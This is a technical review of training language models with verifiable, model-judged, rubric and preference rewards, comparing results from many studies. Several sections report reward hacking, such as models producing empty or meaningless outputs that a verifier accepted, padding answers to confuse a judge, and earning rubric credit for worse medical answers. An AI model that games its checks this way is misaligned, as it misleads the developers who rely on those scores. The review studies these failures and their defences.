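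Transfer from chat to mathematics was much stronger than the reverse. Training on chat requests with a reward model raised the smaller Qwen model's MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 79.2%, although only 4.4% of the requests concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on mathematics raised it to 79.8%. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain from chat training to better reasoning, since few of the base model's errors were correct solutions in the wrong format. However, they counted repetitive or garbled answers as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to write coherent answers.

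The size of the gains depends on which model judges the responses. The mathematics-trained Qwen model scored 29.9% on AlpacaEval with the first judge but 8.9% with a second, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training on chat worked better according to both judges. None of these studies had people judge a model's writing or advice before and after training on mathematics alone.

For longer writing, the available comparisons test the effect of reasoning while answering. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same tasks with long reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 20.9% to 67.3%, but raised its score on WritingBench, which a model grades, only from 71.2 to 71.8. Two other pairs of models showed the same contrast. The Qwen3-8B comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the model had the same training in both modes.

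Liu and colleagues then examined what the models did while reasoning. On mathematics problems, checking an answer and going back to try another approach often led to a correct solution. On writing tasks, the models mostly planned what to cover and rarely checked or revised. If practice on checkable tasks reinforces general habits, looking for mistakes should have been among the first to carry over to writing, but in these models it largely hadn't.

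## Using models to check free-form answers

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is limited mainly by the checker, not the subject. If a checker could recognize a correct answer in medicine or economics however the model worded it, developers could train on those subjects much as they train on mathematics. Another language model is the natural candidate for this checker.

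Fixed rules can't verify the answers to many questions, even in mathematics. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single numerical answer that rules could verify. Across a wider range of subjects, the figure was 45.4%.

### Correct answers that rules reject

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, describe a question that asks how much work it takes to push a box along a rough surface. The reference answer is 4.9 joules. A model answered 4.9 newton-meters, which is the same amount of work, and a rule-based verifier marked it wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) give similar examples:

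| Reference answer | Correct answer that rules rejected |
|---|---|
| π/4 | 45° |
| C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose 4 items from n | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 |
| −4ni | −4in |
| A formula with a product over n, after a few introductory words | The same formula with m in place of n, and no introduction |

Developers can write a rule for each of these cases, but whether an answer matches the answer key sometimes depends on the question. For example, "4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t" is a complete answer if the question asks for the coordinates of points on a line, even if the key labels the coordinates x, y and z.

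Huang and colleagues measured how often such rejections happen. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and had several models answer them. GPT-4o decided which answers matched the reference, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two human raters. Three popular rule-based verifiers then marked the answers from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Almost every answer they accepted was correct, but they also rejected many correct ones. The table gives the share of correct answers that each verifier accepted:

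| Rule-based verifier | Average over four mathematics sets | Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's headline figure of 86% is for the simplest verifier, which mostly compares strings of text. The other two do better on mathematics, but all three reject a large share of correct science answers. Math-Verify also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated. This kind of error could therefore become more common as models improve.

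If a verifier rejects a correct answer but accepts other answers to the same problem, GRPO gives the rejected answer a negative advantage and makes it less likely. Training then favors whatever form of answer the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English.

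Rules can also accept wrong answers, especially when they test something narrower than correctness. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an attacker that kept trying found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. In another study, models had to work out the rule behind a set of labeled examples, but the checking program checked only the labels they predicted. After RLVR, the models often listed labels without finding a rule.

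### From a verdict to a reward

A model-based verifier takes the question, the reference answer and the final answer from the model being trained, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. A generative verifier writes its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative verifier gives the verdict directly. The verdict becomes the reward, and the rest of the training loop stays the same.

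Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than judging it without one. A verifier can recognize that 4.9 newton-meters equals 4.9 joules without being able to solve the friction problem that produced the answer. Su and colleagues point out that without a reference, the verifier would have to find the first mistake in the solution.

The reward can be 1 or 0, or it can reflect the verifier's confidence. Su and colleagues tested both kinds. In essence, their confidence-based reward is:

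r = P(verdict is "correct" | question, reference answer, final answer)

Suppose a verifier gives four answers to one question probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 of being correct. These probabilities measure the verifier's confidence, not how much of each answer is right. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO would give the first two answers an advantage of +1 each and the other two −1. With the probabilities as rewards, the advantages are about +1.41, +0.47, −0.78 and −1.09, so a doubtful match counts for less than a clear one.

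As in the basic form of RLVR, the verifiers in both projects do not check the reasoning and compare only the end of a response with the reference answer.

### Training on many subjects

For General-Reasoner, Ma and colleagues began with about 5 million questions and instructions from the web. They returned to the original pages to find answers written by people, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out about a million questions with short answers that a verifier could check. They then ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on each question eight times, and dropped the questions it always got right as too easy and those it always got wrong as probably faulty. This second filter must also have removed some sound questions that were too hard for Gemini. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects such as physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities.

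Having Gemini mark every answer during training would have cost too much, so the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to imitate its judgements. On 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, the small verifier agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time, while a rule-based verifier agreed 22.2% of the time. The test covered only answers that Gemini accepted, so it doesn't show how often the small verifier accepts wrong answers.

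The effect on training was much smaller than the gap in agreement. Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each verifier:

| Test | Rule-based verifier | Model-based verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 58.1% | 60.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 37.9% | 39.4% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| Mathematics | 50.0% | 50.4% |

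The first three tests are multiple-choice, so they may miss improvements in free-form answers. The runs were also short. The model trained with rules had stopped improving on MMLU-Pro by about step 60, while the other model was still improving.

Training on a wider range of questions mattered more. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on all the subjects scored 39.5% on SuperGPQA, compared with 35.6% for one trained only on the mathematics questions. The broader training also raised the 14-billion-parameter model's mathematics score, but it slightly lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter model.

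Su and colleagues used longer and less tidy reference answers. Their mathematics data came from Chinese school materials, and the reference answers in the test sets averaged 34 to 54 words. The rest of their data came from 638,000 college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education. These questions were originally multiple-choice, but the team removed the incorrect options so that a model had to write its own answer.

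They first checked whether strong models agree about which answers are correct. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 on mathematics and 0.88 on the other subjects. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders would agree 60% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree about 95% of the time. Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, but in the conference version of their paper, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) also report high agreement between strong models and human evaluators.

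The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 judgements by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The answers came from a model in the middle of reinforcement learning, so the verifier saw the sort of untidy output it would later have to mark. Su and colleagues compared several rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.4% | 15.0% |
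| Rules, right or wrong | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| 72-billion-parameter model, right or wrong | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter verifier, right or wrong | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter verifier, probability | 62.9% | 30.0% |

The small verifier did about as well as the much larger model used to train it. When the number of training questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy on the other subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rule-based checking.

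Two features of the experiment probably make the verifier look better than it is. The rule only checked whether the reference answer appeared word for word in the model's answer, which is a poor test when references run to dozens of words. Also, the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model whose judgements trained the verifier graded the final tests. If that Qwen model tends to accept certain wrong answers, the verifier may have learned to reward them, and the Qwen model would mark them correct in the final tests.

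### Complicated formulas and three verifiers

Aggarwal and colleagues trained models on questions whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and other mathematical objects, which can be written in many equivalent forms. To find out which verifiers they could trust, they sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed. Math-Verify alone had accepted 100 of these, and o3 alone had accepted the other 100. Two people judged each answer, and the team kept the 168 on which the two agreed.

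The human verdicts matched o3's in 94% of these cases and Math-Verify's in 6%. So when the two verifiers disagree about a complicated formula, o3 is far more likely to be right. This doesn't show that Math-Verify is usually wrong, because the test leaves out every answer on which they agreed. The paper's figures also imply that Math-Verify had accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and that people judged 88 of those to be wrong. Its near-perfect record on simpler mathematics evidently doesn't carry over to answers like these.

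To see how much the verifier matters in training, Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers: Math-Verify, the small verifier from General-Reasoner, and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI. They did this on each of two sets of problems. The scores are averages over tests with formula, numerical and multiple-choice answers.

| Verifier | Trained on contest problems with mostly numerical answers | Trained on problems with formula answers |
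|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On the contest problems, the choice of verifier changed the average by less than 2 points. Most of the answers were short numbers, so the three verifiers would have given the same reward nearly every time. They often disagree on complicated formulas, and each mistake trains the model on a wrong reward. Training with General-Reasoner's verifier left the model worse than before.

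This verifier accepted 93% of the correct answers in the 168-case test, slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B did. That doesn't fit Aggarwal and colleagues' explanation that specially trained verifiers are weak mainly because they reject correct answers. The verifier's scores imply that it also accepted 14 of the 93 wrong answers, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 2. The run therefore more likely failed because wrong answers were rewarded, although the paper includes no analysis of what the model learned to write.

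GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it had also written the questions and produced the reference answers by majority vote over eight attempts. But the trained model also improved on independently written tests, such as the 2024 AIME, where its score rose from 12.5% to 22.7%.

Developers can sometimes avoid hard-to-check answers by changing the question. DAPO, for example, rewrote problems to have integer answers. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested this approach, using new questions on the same topics. Training on numerical answers gave an average of 31.2, almost the same as the 31.8 from formulas, while training on multiple-choice answers gave only 25.2. In mathematics, a developer without a strong verifier can therefore get most of the benefit from well-chosen numerical questions, but this doesn't work for questions that have no numerical version, such as what caused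 a war.

### When training finds the verifier's mistakes

A verifier can appear accurate before it is used in training and still fail once a model trains against it. Huang and colleagues used model-based verifiers to check only the answers that rules had rejected. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model as one of these verifiers and tested it on a fixed set of rejected answers. It recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

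They then used each combination to train Qwen2.5-7B. The first column of scores is an average over six mathematics benchmarks after training on mathematics. The second is accuracy on GPQA after training on questions from science and other subjects.

| Verifier | Mathematics | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% | not tested |
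| Rules, then the same model after fine-tuning | 55.6% | 35.9% |
| Rules, then General-Reasoner's verifier | 57.0% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning the verifier unexpectedly made it worse. After about 450 steps of mathematics training, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to produce outputs that the verifier accepted despite their having no mathematical content. Some were almost empty, and others were long and meaningless. The mathematics score in the table comes from the best point in the run, before accuracy collapsed.

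A worked example shows how a small error rate can lead to this. Suppose that a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and that its verifier accepts 86% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones:

Correct and rewarded: 0.30 × 0.86 = 0.258

Wrong and rewarded: 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014

Share of rewarded answers that are correct: 0.258 / (0.258 + 0.014) ≈ 95%

That looks safe. But the 2% is an average over the wrong answers the model gives now. If the verifier accepts one kind of wrong answer every time, that kind earns a reward of 1, while a correct answer earns only 0.86 on average. Training will then push the model toward the wrong answer. If the share of correct answers stays at 30% while more of the wrong ones take this form, the reward keeps rising:

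| Share of wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Share of rewarded answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.27 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 79% |
| 30% | 0.47 | 55% |
| 60% | 0.68 | 38% |

The verifier is the same in every row, and only the model's answers have changed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalizes this. If a verifier accepts every correct answer, the expected reward is the probability that the model answers correctly plus the probability that it gives a wrong answer the verifier accepts. Training can raise the expected reward by increasing either probability.

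On hard questions, a larger share of the rewarded answers are wrong, because correct answers are rare. If the model in the example were right 1% of the time, only 30% of its rewarded answers would be correct, even before it learned to exploit the checker.

Random mistakes do much less harm than systematic ones. If the verifier in the example errs at random, correct answers earn 0.86 on average and wrong ones 0.02, so training still favors correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, they made the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an unaltered verifier. When a similar trick worked only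 half the time, the model didn't adopt it.

A verifier's mistakes are also more dangerous if it accepts the same wrong answer to many questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes experiments that varied how many questions shared a particular wrong answer, while keeping the proportion of wrong answers the verifier accepted constant. Models exploited the verifier more when more questions shared the answer. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, which suggests that rewarding a wrong answer to one question makes the model more likely to give the same answer to others.

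Model-based verifiers are riskier than rules in practice, even if their error rates look similar. This may be because a language model that accepts a meaningless reply could do so on any question, whereas a rule that mishandles one notation affects only the questions that use it.

### Defences

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. They tested verifiers on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Some general-purpose models accepted more than half of the answers of certain kinds, while xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier, accepted at most about 1% of any main kind. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

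The same tests show why a training run without exploitation is weak evidence that a checking model is safe. The 1.5-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning accepted more than 20% of several kinds of deceptive answer, yet Qwen2.5-7B never exploited this weakness in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-7B wasn't strong enough to find it, in which case a more capable model might.

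Developers can also look for a verifier's mistakes before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the verifier on large numbers of generated answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. Repeated rewards can lead a model to such mistakes during training, even without access to the verifier's code. But passing the test only shows that the verifier can handle the answers in the test.

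Once developers know about an exploit, they can often block it. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to confuse a model-based verifier by adding irrelevant, complicated material to its answers. An extra check on the style of the answers stopped this. *Checking the Checkers* describes a more systematic attempt, in which researchers fine-tuned a judge model on the exploits they had found. In ten training runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, but a fresh search then found new exploits that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

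More accurate verifiers help, but they don't always produce much better models. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed test but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Training time matters too, because the verifier has to mark every sampled answer. When Huang and colleagues combined rules with a small model, the trained model scored 2.3 points higher than with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

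None of these defences has much evidence behind it yet. *Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable mistakes during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### The need for a reference answer

The experiments support the view that the subject itself is not the main barrier. Su and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter verifier's probabilities as rewards, which raised accuracy from 15.2% to 35.6% on humanities questions and from 16.3% to 31.0% on science and engineering questions. Some of this improvement probably came from learning the form of answer the exams require, since fine-tuning on the reference answers without any reasoning raised the average across subjects from 15.0% to 23.1%. Still, once a verifier could score the answers,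 accuracy rose at least as much on the humanities questions as on the scientific ones.

These questions all have answer keys, though. Model-based verifiers can handle different wordings of a known answer, but they have nothing to compare a response with when no one knows the answer or when many different answers would be good. If a developer used one excellent essay as the reference, a verifier that looked for the same meaning would reject an equally good essay that argued the opposite.

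Verifying answers is much harder without a reference answer, especially as models improve. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that, without references, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Some methods, such as VeriFree, need a reference but no separate verifier. VeriFree rewards a model for the probability it assigns to the reference answer. Rubrics replace the reference with a list of criteria, but a model can exploit a judge's mistakes in applying them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a stronger judge reduces this exploitation but does not eliminate it.

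A model-based verifier can help train a model to answer an economics exam question about the usual effect of a price ceiling. It can't check an answer about whether a particular city should adopt rent control, because that depends on local conditions and on whose interests count for more, and there is no reference answer to compare it with.

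## Rewards for tasks without a single correct answer

Researchers have also tried to train models without a verifier that compares answers. Some methods still use a reference text, while others use a list of criteria or have a model score the answer as a whole. Methods that rely less on ground truth let developers train on more kinds of task, but they also give the model being trained more ways to earn high scores for poor work.

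### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, a method that needs a reference answer but no verifier to compare the model's answer with it. The model writes its reasoning, and the program then inserts the reference answer where the model's answer would have gone. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning.

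This follows from the ordinary RLVR objective. Given a question x, the model writes reasoning z and then an answer y, and the verifier returns 1 if y matches the reference y\*. The expected reward is:

J = E_z [ E_y [ 1 if y = y\*, otherwise 0 ] ]

For any one piece of reasoning, the inner average is the chance that the model goes on to write y\*. The model's own token probabilities already give that number, so the program can use it directly instead of sampling an answer and checking it:

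J = E_z [ π(y\* | x, z) ]

The two versions give the same average reward if only one string counts as correct, but VeriFree's reward is less noisy. Suppose some reasoning leads to the right answer 30% of the time. A verifier would return 1 on three tries in ten and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. VeriFree can also learn from problems on which every sampled answer would be wrong. If two attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, a verifier would probably score both 0, but VeriFree gives the second a higher reward.

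Each update also trains the model to write the reference answer after its reasoning, weighted by the same probability. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the weight is small, so the update does little to train the model to write an answer that contradicts its reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with training that used General-Reasoner's verifier:

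| Starting model | Test | Before | Model-based verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 8 billion | SuperGPQA | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier without running a second model. A model trained on the data with all the mathematics removed also improved at mathematics, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that training on knowledge-heavy tasks can improve mathematical performance.

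But the experiment used questions similar to those on exams. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, and the general tests were multiple-choice. VeriFree also gives no direct credit for a correct answer in different words. In a mathematics experiment, adding equivalent versions of each answer improved results slightly.

### Proofs and other long answers

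The raw probability of a long text is too small to be a convenient reward. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The natural logarithm of that number, about −45, is much easier to work with. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents JEPO, a method that uses logarithms to train on long reference answers such as proofs.

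JEPO treats the reasoning as a hidden variable. Many lines of reasoning c could lead to the reference text a\*, and the goal is to raise the probability of a\* averaged over all of them. The logarithm of that average is hard to optimize from samples, so JEPO raises a lower bound on it:

log π(a\* | x) = log E_c [ π(a\* | x, c) ] ≥ E_c [ log π(a\* | x, c) ]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Suppose two equally likely lines of reasoning give the reference text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The logarithm of the average is −1.37, but the bound, which is the average of the logarithms, is −2.65 because 0.01 has a large negative logarithm. JEPO gets closer to the true value by averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm. With four samples, the bound in this example rises to −1.59.

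Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well as RLVR on held-out questions. They then used a harder set in which an automatic checker couldn't handle at least 40% of the reference answers. JEPO could use the whole set for training, but RLVR could learn only from the questions the checker could handle. JEPO ended slightly ahead when a model judge also gave credit for correct answers that the checker had missed. RLVR improved on the uncheckable questions too, so some of its gains extended to questions it couldn't learn from directly.

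The evidence for proofs is much thinner. A model trained with JEPO assigned held-out proofs a higher probability than one fine-tuned on the same data. Tang and colleagues did not grade any proofs the model wrote, because even frontier models at the time had trouble judging them. JEPO's update also trains the model to imitate the reference proof directly, and results were worse without this part, so the reward for good reasoning does not explain all of the improvement.

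The experiment on the harder set also shows why the probability of a reference text is a poor measure of quality. RLVR raised the model's accuracy there without making the reference answers any more probable, because a model can improve by finding other correct answers. This problem would be worse for essays.

### Scoring an answer against criteria

With rubrics, a judge model can give credit to answers that look nothing like the reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger OpenAI model used a reference answer to write a list of criteria (7.5 on average) and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

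In the explicit version of the method, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. RLVR is the special case in which the only criterion is that the answer is correct.

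One question in the medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, far less than the full calculated deficit. The table below shows how two invented answers, one recommending 150 milliequivalents and the other 500, score on a shortened version of the question's rubric.

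| Criterion | Weight | Answer A (150) | Answer B (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula for the total deficit | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Warns about the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 |

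Answer B gets the higher reward even though its dose is more than three times the recommended dose. If the dose criterion had a weight of 2.0, Answer A would get the higher reward, 0.73 to 0.59. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. Their implicit version, which did best overall, shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for a single rating from 1 to 10.

### How much rubrics helped

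The implicit version beat a model trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10, where the judge saw neither a rubric nor a reference answer. It scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 points to 26.2 would count as 31%. The advantage was small but consistent against a stronger baseline, whose judge saw the reference answer.

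A further experiment shows how much the reference answers contributed. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
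| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric that a model had written without seeing a reference answer. Combining the two worked best, so rubrics did not remove the need for ground truth. Rubrics may extend training to medical questions with many acceptable answers, but someone still has to know what a good answer contains, and no one may know that for a choice of research direction.

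### Rewards from preferences alone

A reward model trained on people's preferences needs no reference answer or rubric for each question. Yin and colleagues, who found that chat training with such a model improved mathematics, saw similar gains in code. They started each run from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model:

| Training | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | AlpacaEval |
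|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 58.5% | 44.1% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with a verifier | 14.3% | 82.9% | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 12.5% | 81.1% | 57.6% | 34.3% |
| Chat, with a reward model | 11.7% | 82.3% | 56.4% | 61.2% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, with a reward model | 12.9% | 81.1% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Mathematics with a verifier, then chat with a reward model | 14.7% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 48.8% |

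Chat training improved code nearly as much as mathematics training did, although mathematics training with a verifier did better on the hard AIME problems. As few as 1,000 chat requests produced most of the gain on checkable tests, while AlpacaEval scores kept rising up to 5,000 requests. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference model may already reward correctness and sound reasoning to some extent.

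Some of the gain in code probably came from learning to format programs so the grader could run them. The 8-billion-parameter base model scored only 32.9% on HumanEval, well below the smaller base model, and every kind of training tested on it raised its score to at least 84%. The model in the last row of the table had twice as much training as the others, which may account for its high scores in mathematics and code.

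Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, had much less success with open-ended training on its own. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on ordinary user requests, with a 72-billion-parameter model scoring the answers. After about 50 steps, the responses began to grow abnormally long without containing more real reasoning, and they stopped the run at around step 150.

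The length of the runs may explain the different results. Yin and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses in each of 60 rounds, or about 61,000 in total. Zeng and colleagues' settings imply about 102,000 responses by step 50, so their problems began after more training than Yin and colleagues did in their whole run. Yin and colleagues also limited each response to 3,072 tokens, which leaves less room for padding. The two teams used different reward models as well, so the cause is still uncertain.

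Adding mathematics and science questions with reference answers made Zeng and colleagues' training more stable. They also penalized the model when its answer grew much longer than its reasoning. In a controlled comparison, they trained one copy only on questions with reference answers and another on a mixture that included open-ended requests:

| Test | Reference-answer questions only | Mixture |
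|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.4% | 67.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 48.9% | 48.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 71.5% | 84.8% |

The mixture greatly improved replies to open-ended requests, at least according to a model judge, and barely changed the other scores. This time, training on open-ended requests improved mathematics little, probably because the model was already getting plenty of mathematics training. Zeng and colleagues did not test programming.

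Their larger, 14-billion-parameter model also scored 8.5 on WritingBench, compared with 7.2 for Alibaba's post-trained version of the model with long reasoning turned off. A model graded that test too, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the writing.

Yin and colleagues say that released models are often trained with both verifiers and reward models. They cite Qwen3 and R1, whose developers limited the preference-based part of the training to avoid reward hacking.

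Another way to limit reward hacking is to stop a very high score on one aspect of quality from making up for a poor score on another. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that compares answers along several dimensions and adjusts each dimension's weight if one begins to dominate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this method scored 56.5% on AlpacaEval, about 15 points higher than with GRPO and an ordinary reward model.

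### When training and testing share a judge

If the judge that supplies the reward also grades the final test, a higher score may mean only that the model has learned to write answers that judge rates highly. In the main HealthBench comparison, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both. Their smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing in this respect, because that test has an answer key.

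Grading with a second judge can show how much of a gain depends on the first judge. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that a model's average rubric score rose by 0.039 when graded by the judge used in training, but by 0.023 when graded by a different one. The second judge graded newly generated answers, so chance may account for some of the difference. When Yin and colleagues used a second judge, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13. The chat-trained model still led on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

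Using a different judge doesn't solve the problem if both judges have the same biases. For example, both may reward confident, well-organized answers, whether or not the content is right. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had clinical specialists and several models compare the same pairs of medical answers. The model judges generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best, but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 tended to favor its own answers, and the average correlation between its rankings and the specialists' was slightly negative (−0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1).

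Weak judges can also fail to recognize good writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares expert human writing with text by a strong model, Muse Spark 1.1. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, rated Muse Spark's stories and encyclopedia articles above the human ones, but none of the three more capable judges did. A developer who trained on the weak judge's scores might conclude that the model had nothing left to learn from the experts.

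A larger judge isn't always better for training, though. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge produced results competitive with those from a 235-billion-parameter judge, as scored by a separate model. The paper argues that a training judge mainly needs to apply a given rubric reliably, which may be easier than deciding what makes an answer good.

### High rubric scores for worse answers

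*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how far training can drive rubric scores away from quality. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then had three frontier models from different companies grade the same answers against the same rubrics. At each stage of training, they calculated:

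exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three graders reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the apparent new progress was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. The two judges made similar mistakes, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

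Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so their training may have rewarded some of the same mistakes. Part of their gain could still be real. When the Scale AI researchers tested their medical models on HealthBench, the run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved at first. Its score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450, while the run with the better judge kept improving to the end.

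Even accurate grading could not make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
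| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

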